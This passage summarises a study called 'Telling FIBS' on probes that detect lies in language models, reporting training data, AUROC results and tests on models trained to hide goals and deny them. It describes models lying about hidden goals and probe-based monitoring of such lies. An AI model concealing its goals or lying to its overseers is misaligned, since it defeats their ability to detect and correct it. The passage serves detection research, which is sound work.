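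*Telling FIBS* shows that probes can do much better on trained lies. Its researchers trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 types. In most of them, a follow-up question asks whether the previous answer was truthful. Honest and dishonest answers each appear with both honest and dishonest replies to the follow-up, so a "yes" or "no" alone doesn't reveal a lie.

They then tested the probes on models with hidden goals, the setting in which Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. Two trained models denied having a particular goal, and only one of them was lying. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. Since the lies and the honest denials came from different models, a general difference between the models' scores could have produced this result. But in another test, probes distinguished a model's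 real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which is harder to explain that way.

The probe that compared the two denials is a small neural network that takes input from six layers of the model and all the text of the final exchange. Its success is evidence that one rule covers both ordinary falsehoods and trained lies, though the rule may be too complicated for a single lie direction to capture. The success also suggests that at least some trained models represent their denials as false, since a probe that learned from other falsehoods would otherwise be unlikely to flag them.
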